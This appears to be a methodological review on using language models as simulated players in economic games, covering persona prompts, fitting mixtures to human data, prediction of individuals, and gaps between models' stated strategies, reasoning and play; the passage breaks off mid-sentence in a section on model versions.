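A researcher who wants a model to stand in for a population needs varied answers, but a model that isn't told whom to be gives very few different ones. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 play ten roles from well-known economic games with no description of the player, and its choices in most roles fell on one or two values. In the dictator game, one of those tested, people who divided $100 gave away $26 on average, with a standard deviation of $22. Newer models are no more varied. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, ran the same survey 200 times with no information about the respondent. On the average question, 98 per cent of the replies were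 identical.

To vary the simulated players, researchers usually give each one a different persona prompt. A study that does this can support three claims, which are easy to confuse: that the model follows the persona, so that a player with a selfish persona keeps the money; that the simulated choices have the same distribution as people's; or that each simulated player chooses as one particular person would.

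Suppose 50 of 100 people give away half their money and the other 50 give nothing. A researcher simulates each person with a language model, tossing a coin to decide whether the prompt describes someone fair or someone selfish. If the model follows every prompt, the simulated distribution will closely match the real one, but only about half of the predictions for individual people will be correct.

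### What goes into the persona

| Procedure | What the prompt contains | Human data required |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written motive | A sentence such as "You only care about your own payoff" | None |
| Demographic profile | Age, gender, race, politics and so on | None, or the population's make-up |
| Measured traits | One real person's scores for altruism, patience, risk aversion and so on | A set of tests for each person |
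| Interview | A transcript, sometimes with survey answers | Hours of each person's time |
| Fitted mixture | Any of the above, with a weight on each persona | Choices in at least one game |

The first four procedures determine what each simulated player is like, and the fifth determines how many players of each kind there are. Interviews cost the most. Park and colleagues paid each of 1,052 American adults $60 for a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, followed by surveys and games. Simulating one person's 244 answers from the transcript cost about 72 cents.

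### Does the model obey?

Horton and colleagues took six dictator games from Charness and Rabin's 2002 paper, in which a player chooses between two pairs of payoffs. They wrote three personas, each of which cared about only one thing: fairness between the players, the total payoff, or its own payoff. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek played every game 100 times with each persona. Without a persona, Llama tended to be selfish and the other three tended to maximise the total. With a persona, all four models almost always chose what it implied. The exceptions were in a game where the most equal option was spiteful. DeepSeek and Llama did not choose that option even when the prompt told them to care only about fairness, so a persona may not entirely replace a model's usual behaviour.

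These models are now old, and the original 2023 experiments used GPT-3. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) reports that the personas worked in the newer versions of GPT-3 but made no difference in the older ones. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish personas, which had some of the intended effect, more clearly in a one-shot dictator game than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One would expect this difference even from a perfectly obedient model, since a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate in a repeated game.

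Jackson and colleagues described personas with numbers instead of sentences, using prompts such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5". Higher altruism scores increased giving or investment in the dictator, trust and public goods games for GPT-4.1 and for four newer models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They had little effect in a game about risk, where choices don't affect anyone else's payoff. Scores for "strategic sophistication" had less reliable effects. Higher scores lowered guesses in the game of guessing two thirds of the average, as expected, but in other games their effects were mostly weak and varied between models.

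### Does the distribution match?

Obedient personas can reproduce a human distribution if the researcher mixes them in the right proportions. Horton and colleagues chose the proportions by least squares. If persona *k* takes the first option in game *g* with probability *p*ₖg, and a share *h*g of people take it, the weights *w*ₖ minimise

Σg (Σₖ *w*ₖ*p*ₖg − *h*g)²

with no weight below zero and a total of 1. In one of Charness and Rabin's games, the player can keep 600 and give the other player 300, or keep 500 and give 700. The selfish persona should take the first option and the other two personas the second, so a weight of 0.53 on the selfish persona predicts that 53 per cent of people will keep 600.

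| Model | Total payoff | Fairness | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

In games like the one above, the fair persona and the total-payoff persona make the same choice, so the weight on one can account for people who resemble the other. The zeros therefore don't mean that nobody cares about fairness. The similarity of the rows is also unsurprising if every model follows its persona prompt, because each row is then a fit of the same three rules to the same human data. A spreadsheet containing those rules would give much the same weights. A language model is more useful in games where the motive alone does not determine the choice.

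Horton and colleagues therefore tested the mixtures on two-stage games, in which the first player either picks an allocation or lets the second player choose between two others. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixtures. Taking square roots, the predicted share choosing an option was typically wrong by about 43 percentage points without personas and still by about 31 with the mixtures.

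In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) gave each of 1,000 simulated players one real person's scores on 21 behavioural measures, along with that person's age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test. A second version used only six of the measures. The players divided 100 coins in an ultimatum game. Kitadai and colleagues compared the results with human play using the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting each from lowest to highest, pairing them off in order and averaging the gaps. The table shows how much personas reduced the distance.

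| Model | Proposers, 6 traits | Proposers, 21 traits | Responders, 6 traits | Responders, 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 18% | 53% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 13% | 36% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 23% | 64% | 24% |

Responders improved more than proposers, perhaps because a proposer also has to guess what the other player will refuse, and a list of traits gives little information about that. But the comparison is biased towards the personas. The temperature was zero, so the proposers without personas were 1,000 repetitions of one prompt and could hardly vary. Almost any text that differed between players would have added some spread, and Kitadai and colleagues had no control that varied the prompt without using personas. They also took the traits from one group of people and the human play from another, so their study can't test whether a simulated player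 chooses as the person it was based on would.

The type-vector study by Jackson and colleagues is much larger, with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly university students playing in class. A type vector lists levels from 1 to 5 for some or all of five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. Using all five gives 3,125 possible vectors. For each role in each game, the researchers chose the mixture of vectors that minimised the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human choices. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough for the two distributions to overlap closely in most roles. When the researchers selected the best traits separately for each role, two were often enough to bring the distance within the sampling error of 1,000 real choices. The fit was worst in the guessing game, although using all five traits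 still reduced the distance there by 84 per cent.

The researchers fitted the weights separately for each role, so the share of trusting players in the mixture may change greatly from one game to the next. This makes a close fit quite easy. If the personas together choose every amount from $0 to $100, some set of weights will reproduce *any* distribution of gifts, whatever the content of the personas. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that a good fit does not establish what motivates people. They offer type vectors as a way to model human behaviour, and the harder tests of the method use one vector per person.

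### Does it predict the individual?

Jackson and colleagues took 1,734 people who had played at least five roles and looked for the single vector that best matched all of each person's choices. The median error, as a share of the range of possible choices, was 28.8 per cent without a persona and 13.2 per cent with the best single trait. For about a quarter of the people (448), no vector came within 10 per cent. Most of these people had made only five choices, and with all five traits there were 3,125 vectors to choose from, so some of the good matches must be luck.

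Predicting a game that played no part in choosing the vector avoids this problem. The type vectors' error in this test was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game, though this figure uses the number of traits that turned out best for each game. Guessing with a randomly drawn human choice gave 1.43 times the model's error, but a random draw is easy to beat. If choices are spread evenly over the range, always predicting the median has three quarters of the error of a random draw, or about 1.07 on this scale. The type vectors may therefore do no better than one fixed answer for everybody, but unlike the median, they need no human data from the new game.

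Park and colleagues made this comparison directly. Their participants played five games for real money and played them again two weeks later. The games were the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the average error in predicting the first set of choices, as a share of the range.

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |
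| Open-weight model trained on other participants, given demographics only | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with a demographic profile | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 0.28 |
| The average choice in each game, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and surveys | 0.29 |
| Random guessing | 0.39 |

The model in the second row gave every participant the same five answers, and it still had a smaller error than any of the simulations of individuals.

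Within a single game, choices simulated from two-hour interviews had an average correlation of 0.11 with the choices of the people interviewed. People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44, and correcting for this inconsistency raises the first figure only to 0.19. On survey questions about attitudes and circumstances, the interviews raised accuracy from 60.4 to 69.4 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for people's own repeated answers. The interviews therefore seem to reveal a good deal about people's opinions but very little about how they will divide money with a stranger.

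Park and colleagues also report a much higher correlation, which is easy to confuse with this one. For each person, they correlated the five simulated choices with the five real ones, and the average was 0.48 for simulations based on interviews. This correlation can be high even if a simulation uses no information about the individual, since nearly everyone makes larger choices in some games than in others. The average was 0.56 for simulations based on demographic profiles and 0.90 for people's own second attempts.

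The simulations based on interviews also varied only 0.43 times as much as people did in the typical game. That is too little variety for a simulated population but too much for predicting individuals, because most of it did not match the actual differences between people. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.11 with the true values minimise their squared error when they vary 0.11 times as much as those values do.

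### The right amount of cooperation from the wrong rules

Failing to predict individuals can be a problem even when a researcher only needs the group's behaviour, as Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) show in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine open-weight models on a regular grid, where each player has four neighbours, and continued with Llama 4 because its overall cooperation was closest to people's. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

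On the grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average and Llama 4 in 29 per cent. The standard deviation across players was 17 percentage points for people and only 7 for the model. In a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the standard deviations were closer, at 16 points for people and 15 for the model. Even there, simulated players who all cooperated with the same probability, set to the human average, matched the human distribution of cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did.

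The model's rules for deciding whether to cooperate also differed from people's. After a round in which a player had cooperated on the grid, the model's probability of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After a defection, it responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to people. Personas that mentioned being a student, a gender or both made little difference, as did giving the players random temperatures. Replacing a fifth of the players with players that chose by coin toss improved some of the measures, but the model's rules still differed from people's.

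A simulation like this might forecast cooperation reasonably well in a repeat of the same experiment. It would be worse at predicting the effect of changing the network or paying a few players to cooperate, because that effect depends on how each player responds to its neighbours.

### Estimating what the prompt put there

Persona prompts can also determine the social preferences that a researcher estimates. If a prompt describes the player as caring only about its own payoff, and the researcher then fits a Fehr–Schmidt utility function and finds a β near zero, the estimate measures how well the model followed the prompt. Averaging over several personas does not solve this, because the average depends on the mixture the researcher chose. Suppose a fair persona behaves as if β were 0.8 and a selfish one as if it were 0. A mixture with 60 per cent fair players has an average β of 0.48, and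 other mixtures could give any average between 0 and 0.8. Fitting the mixture's weights to human data makes the average informative about people, but not about the model's own preferences.

The circularity is harder to see in the ultimatum study. The 21 measures included altruism, dislike of having more or less than others, and willingness to punish, which economists use to explain why people refuse low offers. A model given a high score for disliking inequality that then refuses 10 coins out of 100 is partly following an instruction. The result would be more informative if the people who supplied the scores had also played the game, because the researchers could then check whether the model turns a given score into the right number of refusals.

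An interview about someone's childhood, work and family doesn't contain the answer the way a prompt that names a trait does. The interview study is therefore a fairer test than a trait study, and its poor results in the games are stronger evidence than a trait study's good ones.

### Held-out games, neutral personas and repeated answers

The most useful check is to fix the personas and their weights, then predict play in a game that wasn't used to fit them. The researcher should also choose the number of traits before looking at the new results. The new game should differ from the old ones in more than its numbers. In the 12-token game described earlier, a subject with a fair persona has to decide whether fairness means equal tokens or equal payoffs. To support claims about individuals, the predictions have to be more accurate than guessing the median human choice. To support claims about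 a population, they have to be more accurate than using the distribution of choices from a similar game that people have already played.

A second check uses personas that should be irrelevant to play. Jackson and colleagues tried traits such as a preference for the colour orange and the amount of milk in one's coffee. A single irrelevant trait substantially improved the match to individuals, because any text that changes the model's choices gives the search more candidates. Further irrelevant traits added little, while two or more economic traits fitted better than the same number of irrelevant ones. A persona's value should therefore be measured by its improvement over an irrelevant persona, which is smaller than its improvement over no persona. A similar check for real people's data gives each simulated player somebody else's interview. If the error stays the same, the interviews add no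 information about the individual.

The third check is to ask every persona the same question several times and compare the variance within personas with the variance between them. For people, the correlation of 0.44 between two attempts implies that roughly 44 per cent of the variance is between individuals. Park and colleagues' simulations gave almost the same answers each time, so nearly all their variance was between personas. In an older experiment by Horton and colleagues, GPT-4 judged price rises while playing people with six different political views. In about half of the 24 combinations of view and price, GPT-4 gave the same reply all 100 times.

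Suppose 640 of 1,000 personas always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and the rest always defect. Their cooperation rate matches that of Park and colleagues' participants, 64 per cent of whom cooperated. But every persona would make the same choice again two weeks later, whereas only about 74 per cent of people would if the correlation between their two choices in this game is also 0.44. Adding more personas would not correct this difference. The effective sample size is limited by the number of personas, not the number of replies.

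One possible remedy is to ask the model how likely the person is to choose each option, then draw the answer at random from those probabilities. Park and colleagues asked for such probabilities on survey questions and found them well calibrated, meaning that answers the model gave a 70 per cent chance occurred about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration would need to be tested separately for the games, since the interviews helped with survey answers but not with the games.

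## Comparing stated strategies and elicited preferences with play

Researchers can ask a language model to describe its strategy. This takes one reply, while estimating the strategy from moves can take thousands, so researchers would save a lot of work if models played the way they say they do. There are three ways to check this, and a model can pass one test and fail another. Researchers can compare the strategy a model announces before a match with the moves it then makes. They can compare the reasoning it writes in a round with its move in that round. Or they can estimate its preferences from simple questions, such as a choice between (10, 0) and (5, 5), and see whether those preferences predict its choices in a more complex game.

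### Scoring an announced strategy

The researcher first turns the model's announcement into a rule that gives a move after every history. "I will play tit-for-tat" is precise enough, but "I will cooperate as long as you do" fits tit-for-tat, GRIM and several other strategies. The researcher can resolve the ambiguity by asking a follow-up question, such as what the model would do if its partner defected once and then cooperated again. The researcher should settle on the rule before looking at any moves.

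The researcher then applies the rule to the match as it was actually played. The prediction for round 8, for example, depends on what both players did in rounds 1 to 7, even if the model had already broken its own rule by then. Finally, the researcher lists the rival rules the model might be following and scores only the rounds in which the announced rule and a rival prescribe different moves.

Suppose a model says it will play TFT and then plays 100 rounds. Its partner defects in 10 rounds, not including the last. The model retaliates after two of the defections and cooperates in every other round.

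| Rule | Agreement over all 100 rounds | Agreement in the 10 rounds after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 92% | 20% |
| ALLC | 98% | 80% |

The two rules prescribe the same move in the other 90 rounds, so the 92 per cent mostly reflects how rarely the partner defected. The ten informative rounds are enough to reject the model's claim that it plays TFT, because a TFT player that made errors in 20 per cent of its moves would retaliate at most twice in only about one match in 13,000. But ten rounds are too few to estimate how often the model retaliates, since two retaliations out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent.

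ALLC doesn't quite fit either, because an ALLC player never retaliates. If both retaliations followed a second defection in a row, the model may be playing tit-for-two-tats and describing it loosely. It may also be forgiving most defections at random. If a model announces random forgiveness, it needs a different score, which compares the announced probability of forgiving with the observed frequency. A model may score badly simply because it can't act with the probability it states.

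When an experiment adds noise to the moves, the score should use the move the model chose, not the one that was played. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the software reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10 per cent. If the score used the moves as played, a model that said it would play TFT and did so every round would still seem to depart from it in about one round out of ten.

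### Announcements that the other player can read

A model that announces its strategy to its partner may be trying to influence the partner. *Playing Against the Machine*, the experiment in which people played against GPT-5.2, classified the strategies each side stated in the chat. When the chat took place before each match, GPT-5.2 stated TFT in 51 per cent of cases, GRIM in 17 per cent, and an unspecified form of conditional cooperation in 28 per cent. People stated no identifiable strategy 79 per cent of the time.

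The estimates from GPT-5.2's moves in that condition, given earlier, were 47 per cent TFT and 43 per cent GRIM. The two figures for TFT are close, but the matches in which GPT-5.2 announced TFT may not be the ones in which it played TFT, so checking whether it did what it announced requires a match-by-match comparison. The vague promises could account for the extra GRIM. If a threat to play GRIM works, the partner never defects, and the moves don't show whether GPT-5.2 would have carried out the threat.

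Promises about a single round are easier to check. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment, players with a neutral persona broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Players told to deceive broke 84 per cent, which mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

A model can also break a promise because it has confused the options. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports a match in which Claude proposed that both players choose Option B, the cooperative move, and then defected. In another match, Claude described mutual Option A as cooperation, although A was defection. A researcher who read only the word "cooperate" in the second match would record a lie, so the comprehension check should ask which option is cooperation and which is defection.

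### Reasoning and the move that follows it

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros collected the largest set of written reasoning from these games. They ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played one another and scripted strategies. The models wrote a short rationale before each move, nearly 32,000 in all. Two language models then coded a random tenth of the rationales for whether they mentioned how long the game might last and whether they offered a hypothesis about the opponent.

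Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the rationales guide the moves, rather than being "spandrels", by-products with no function. They argue that the model writes the rationale first, so the text can affect the move, and that the content of the rationale correlates with the move. With a 25 per cent chance of the game ending after each round, Gemini cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time when its rationale mentioned the length of the game and 81.6 per cent when it didn't. After a defection, OpenAI's model retaliated 76.2 per cent of the time if its rationale discussed the opponent's strategy, and never if it didn't.

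These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. An opponent's earlier hostile moves could lead a model both to discuss the opponent and to retaliate. The coding method may also produce part of the result. One of the two coders counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves as a hypothesis about the opponent. By that definition, a retaliation would lack a hypothesis only if the model's rationale never mentioned the defection, and models would rarely omit it.

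Mistakes are better evidence that stated reasoning influences play. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, 146 of the coded Gemini rationales mentioned the length of the game, and only one of them was followed by cooperation. In that rationale, described earlier, Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33. The wrong number and the unusual move would be unlikely to appear together if the reasoning had no influence. But this is a single case, and a model already inclined to cooperate might have produced the wrong number as a justification.

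A more direct test would be to change "four" to "1.33" in Gemini's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and repeat this many times to see whether it now defects. This requires a model that can continue from edited text, which rules out many commercial ones.

A rationale can also contain the right facts but reach a poor decision that doesn't follow from them. In the same tournament, a rationale from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini included the 75 per cent chance of ending but favoured cooperation because this "could foster trust". The move matched the rationale, and the model cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves.

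Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two steps separately in poker. To compare the model's conclusion with its action, Wang used two parsers. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", and the other read a decision line required by the prompt.

| Model | Mismatch, phrases in free text | Mismatch, decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
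| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the first parser, which often extracted an action the model had mentioned but rejected. Researchers should therefore ask the model for a decision line. But the low figures in the last column are only weak evidence of consistency, because a model that has just written "call" only has to copy that word to be consistent.

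The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify a call, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one case Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the minimum at 0.167, stated a rule under which it should raise, and then called. Misapplied rules like this made up a third of the errors Wang could classify, and 99.5 per cent of these misapplications were on the cautious side. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. A model may therefore use its stated strategy in its calculations and still depart from it in a predictable direction.

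### Stated and enacted depth of reasoning

In the poker study, a researcher can check every step against a rule. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did something similar for strategic depth in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. In level-*k* theory, a level-0 player chooses without considering the other players, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to players one level below.

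A move reveals a player's level only if every level implies a different move, and many games don't meet this condition. Suppose two players must divide ten items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims three items, level 1 claims the other seven, and level 2 claims the same three as level 0. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which the levels stay distinct up to level 9 or 10. In one of them, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and earns that amount, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the other player or 8 for being exactly 1 below. Level 0 names 70, level 1 names 68, level 2 names 66, and level 10 names 50.

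Each reply received two scores. The stated depth came from the opponent's move that the model predicted in its reasoning, as extracted by another language model, and the enacted depth came from the number the model submitted. When the prompt described the opponent's level, the two depths were almost identical for all four models tested. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right number in the 50-to-70 game only 49 per cent of the time, though it was within one level 99 per cent of the time. Beyond level 4, it usually stopped one step early in both its reasoning and its move.

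In a second condition, the models saw 30 of the opponent's past moves instead of a description. With the most consistent opponents, stated and enacted depth again agreed at most levels. The main exception was a level-9 opponent, whose usual move is 52. The models identified it correctly, but in 64 of 80 trials they named 70 instead of 50. Zhang and Sarkar count this as a failure to act on the belief.

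The gap between belief and action looks more like a sensible response to noise. The simulated opponents chose by a logit rule, and by Zhang and Sarkar's formula a level-9 opponent names 52 only about 76 per cent of the time. Naming 50 then earns about 68 points on average, while naming 70 earns a certain 70. Against a level-8 opponent, the corresponding undercut still earns about 72, which is more than 70. The scoring rule assumed that a player who expects 52 is certain of it, and the gap appears just where this assumption changes the best choice.

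### Beliefs that models don't act on

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such gaps inside the models. In one of their tasks, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly played two-action games against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers asked the models to estimate that probability, and also trained a probe, a linear model that predicts it from the language model's activations. The probe's output, which they call the model's internal belief, was more accurate than the model's stated estimate.

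The models made poor use of this information. The best reply to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of games. Acting on the stated beliefs would also have raised payoffs. Llama's payoffs were only 34.4 per cent of the way from random play to the best possible play.

The finding about payoffs is solid, but "belief" may be too strong a word. A linear predictor given only the information in the prompt did nearly as well as the probe on this task, because the opponent's strategy is close to the frequency of its past moves. So the result is roughly that the models would have done better by counting the opponent's moves and choosing the best reply. Beliefs are also irrelevant in many such games. If a model's four payoffs are independent random numbers, then in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and a model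 that chooses the other action has failed to compare payoffs.

Two further experiments bear on whether the models use the belief. Shifting the activations towards a different belief moved the models' play in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed their play much more, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The prompt for these games allowed only a single-letter answer, so a model that reasons first may well show a smaller gap.

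### How the question changes the gap

Other studies compare the general principles a model endorses with its choices in specific situations. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models a yes-or-no question about a principle and then had them choose in several scenarios. Their simplest measure is the absolute difference between the rates at which a model endorses and follows a principle. A model that endorses a principle 90 per cent of the time and follows it 50 per cent of the time scores 0.4. The average over 23 principles was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

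Some of these differences are not contradictions. In one example, the model answers whether *people* prioritise looks over money when choosing a partner, then chooses a partner while playing a man called Peter. It can consistently answer that most people prioritise looks and have Peter choose the higher earner. A difference between the general answer and the specific choice shows inconsistency only if both concern the same preference.

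Even with suitable questions, the size of the gap depends on the answers that the researcher allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They tried three versions:

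| Comparisons of values | Dilemmas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose one | Must choose one | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose one | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

The second version gives higher correlations because it excludes neutral answers and keeps only comparisons where the model has a clear preference. In the third version, many models were neutral on most of the dilemmas, which left too few choices for a stable ranking. None of the three versions gives the true gap, so researchers comparing elicited preferences with play should choose the answer format in advance. They should also report how often the model was neutral, because a model that is indifferent between (10, 0) and (5,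 5) doesn't contradict itself by taking either.

### Fifteen elicitation tasks and three dilemmas

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fitted one utility function both to elicitation tasks and to games, so that the two sets of estimates are in the same units. The function is

*U* = {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)*X* + θₐ*Y*] − θₑ|*X* − *Y*| + θᵥ*E*} / 10

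Here *X* is the model's total earnings, *Y* is its partner's, and *E* is an environmental score that earns nobody any money. θₘ is the weight on money, and θₐ is the share of that weight on the partner's earnings. θₑ measures dislike of unequal earnings, with negative values indicating a preference for them, and θᵥ is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ add up to 1. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt function, this one weights inequality the same whether the model earns more or less than its partner.

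The elicitation part used 15 instruments. Ten were established ones from economics and psychology, and the researchers designed the other five. The instruments included dividing money at different exchange rates and giving up money to retire carbon emission permits.

The games lasted one to five rounds, and in each round both players chose a number from 0 to 10. In a public goods game, the number was a contribution that benefited the partner. In a collective-risk dilemma, the players risked losing part of their money if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In a common-pool resource dilemma, the number was the effort each player put into harvesting a shared stock that could collapse. The partner followed a script, which the prompt described to the model. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played 500 scenarios of every game and repeated 100 of them ten times.

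A small contribution could mean that the model cares little about its partner, or that it hasn't thought about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five behavioural parameters together with the preferences:

| Parameter | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Discounting (δ) | Later consequences count for less than immediate ones |
| One-step planning (ω) | In a share ω of decisions, the model considers only the current round |
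| Precision (β) | How closely choices follow the calculated values, like λ in the logit rule |
| Repetition (*b*) | A tendency to repeat the previous choice or to avoid it |
| Lapse (ε) | In a share ε of decisions, the model picks one of the 11 numbers at random |

The probability of a choice is

*P* = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*P*₁ + ω*P*₂] + ε/11

where *P*₁ is its probability when the model plans to the end of the game and *P*₂ its probability when it plans one round. Precision and repetition enter through both. If full planning gives a contribution of 4 a probability of 0.8, one-step planning gives it 0.1, ω is 0.25 and ε is 0.1, the model contributes 4 with a probability of 0.57.

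Without a persona, the models seemed to have different preferences in the elicitation tasks than in the games. In the elicitation tasks, all three gave their partner's earnings about the same weight as their own and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, they put a weight close to zero on their partner's earnings and a lower weight on the environment, sometimes also near zero. They gave inequality little weight in both settings.

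These differences imply very different play. Suppose each token contributed to the public good gives 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. In the last round, a player who cares only about how much money each of them gets should contribute everything if θₐ is above 0.43 and nothing if it is below. The elicited value of about 0.5 therefore predicts full contributions, while the value from the games predicts none.

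Abels and colleagues checked this with choices from the final round, where planning ahead can't matter. For every model and game, the actual choices earned the model more than the elicited preferences predicted. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept much more for themselves than predicted. The prediction errors for the partner's earnings and the environment varied with the model and the game, so no simple correction would make the elicited preferences predict play.

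The study also gave each model 24 personas with different priorities, 23 of which had a defined numerical target. The estimates correlated fairly well with these targets, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. They reflected extreme priorities better than moderate ones. In the games, personas with target weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on money had almost the same average estimated weight (0.47 and 0.48). A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

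### Predicting choices that played no part in the fit

Both sets of estimates can fit their own data well, so goodness of fit can't show which one describes the model's preferences. Held-out prediction is a better test, and it is also the most useful check on personas. The data to hold out should depend on the claim being tested. Predicting new replies to a familiar prompt shows only that the model is consistent under that prompt. Predicting choices under new payoffs tests the utility function, and predicting play in another game tests whether the preferences are the model's own or specific to the task.

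Abels and colleagues did the last two. Within each game, they fitted the parameters to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted the rest, keeping all repetitions of a scenario together so that no held-out prompt was used in the fit. Estimating preferences and behaviour together gave better predictions than either assuming that the model acted optimally on its persona's priorities or fixing those priorities and estimating only the behavioural parameters. The departures from the personas were therefore systematic and not just errors in the estimates.

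They then used the parameters from one game to predict the choices in another without refitting. In most cases the transferred parameters predicted the chosen number at least as accurately as the benchmark of optimal play on the persona's priorities, although the transferred model had no access to the persona. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma worked best. Those from the common-pool game predicted the public goods game less well, and for Muse they were less accurate than the benchmark.

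The transferred parameters did even better on a measure that penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Part of this advantage arises because the benchmark gave almost all the probability to a single choice each time, so it would have lost on this measure even with the right preferences. Suppose two methods each predict the right number 80 per cent of the time. One gives its predicted number a probability of 99.9 per cent and the other gives it 70 per cent, and each divides the remainder equally among the other ten numbers. The average penalty is 1.84 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

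The transfer results also depend on the personas. A model told to care only about money will play any game differently from one told to care only about the environment, and this alone produces high correlations between games. Swapping the fitted parameters of similar personas before predicting their play would show whether smaller differences between personas also transfer.

### Is the gap in the model or in the analysis?

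A defender of the elicited preferences can reply that they are correct and that the researcher has misjudged what the model expects or how far ahead it plans. This objection is serious in ordinary games. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, for example, a player who values each of the other player's points at half of one of her own (*a* = 0.5) cooperates if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is below two thirds. If she puts it at 80 per cent, she defects. A researcher who assumes she puts it at 50 per cent will conclude that *a* is below 0.43, and will find a gap between her stated and revealed preferences that doesn't exist.

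Abels and colleagues' final-round test removes most of this objection, because the prompt states the partner's rule and no rounds remain to plan for. The gap persisted, but other explanations remain possible. Each game had only one description, so the wording could be responsible. The models may also have given less weight to the payoff of a partner that the prompt presented as a fixed rule. And the final round of a dilemma takes more arithmetic than a choice between two sums of money. Abels and colleagues caution that joint fitting doesn't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making, and that mistaken expectations about an unknown partner could distort the preference estimates.

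When the partner's behaviour is unknown, the researcher can ask the model what it expects, in a separate copy of the conversation, and then fit the preferences twice, once with the model's stated expectations and once with expectations the researcher assumes. Sobotka and colleagues' results suggest that the model may not act on the expectations it states, so agreement between the two fits is stronger evidence than either fit alone. The researcher can also add parameters for beliefs and planning, but with enough of them almost any stated preference can fit almost any play. The researcher should therefore keep these parameters only if they also improve predictions of new choices.

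## Recording model versions and repeating the study

Testing a set of estimates on new choices assumes that the same model makes the old choices and the new ones. With a commercial model, this assumption can fail without notice. If a model cooperates in 60 per cent of games in March and 50 per cent in June, the fall has four possible sources:

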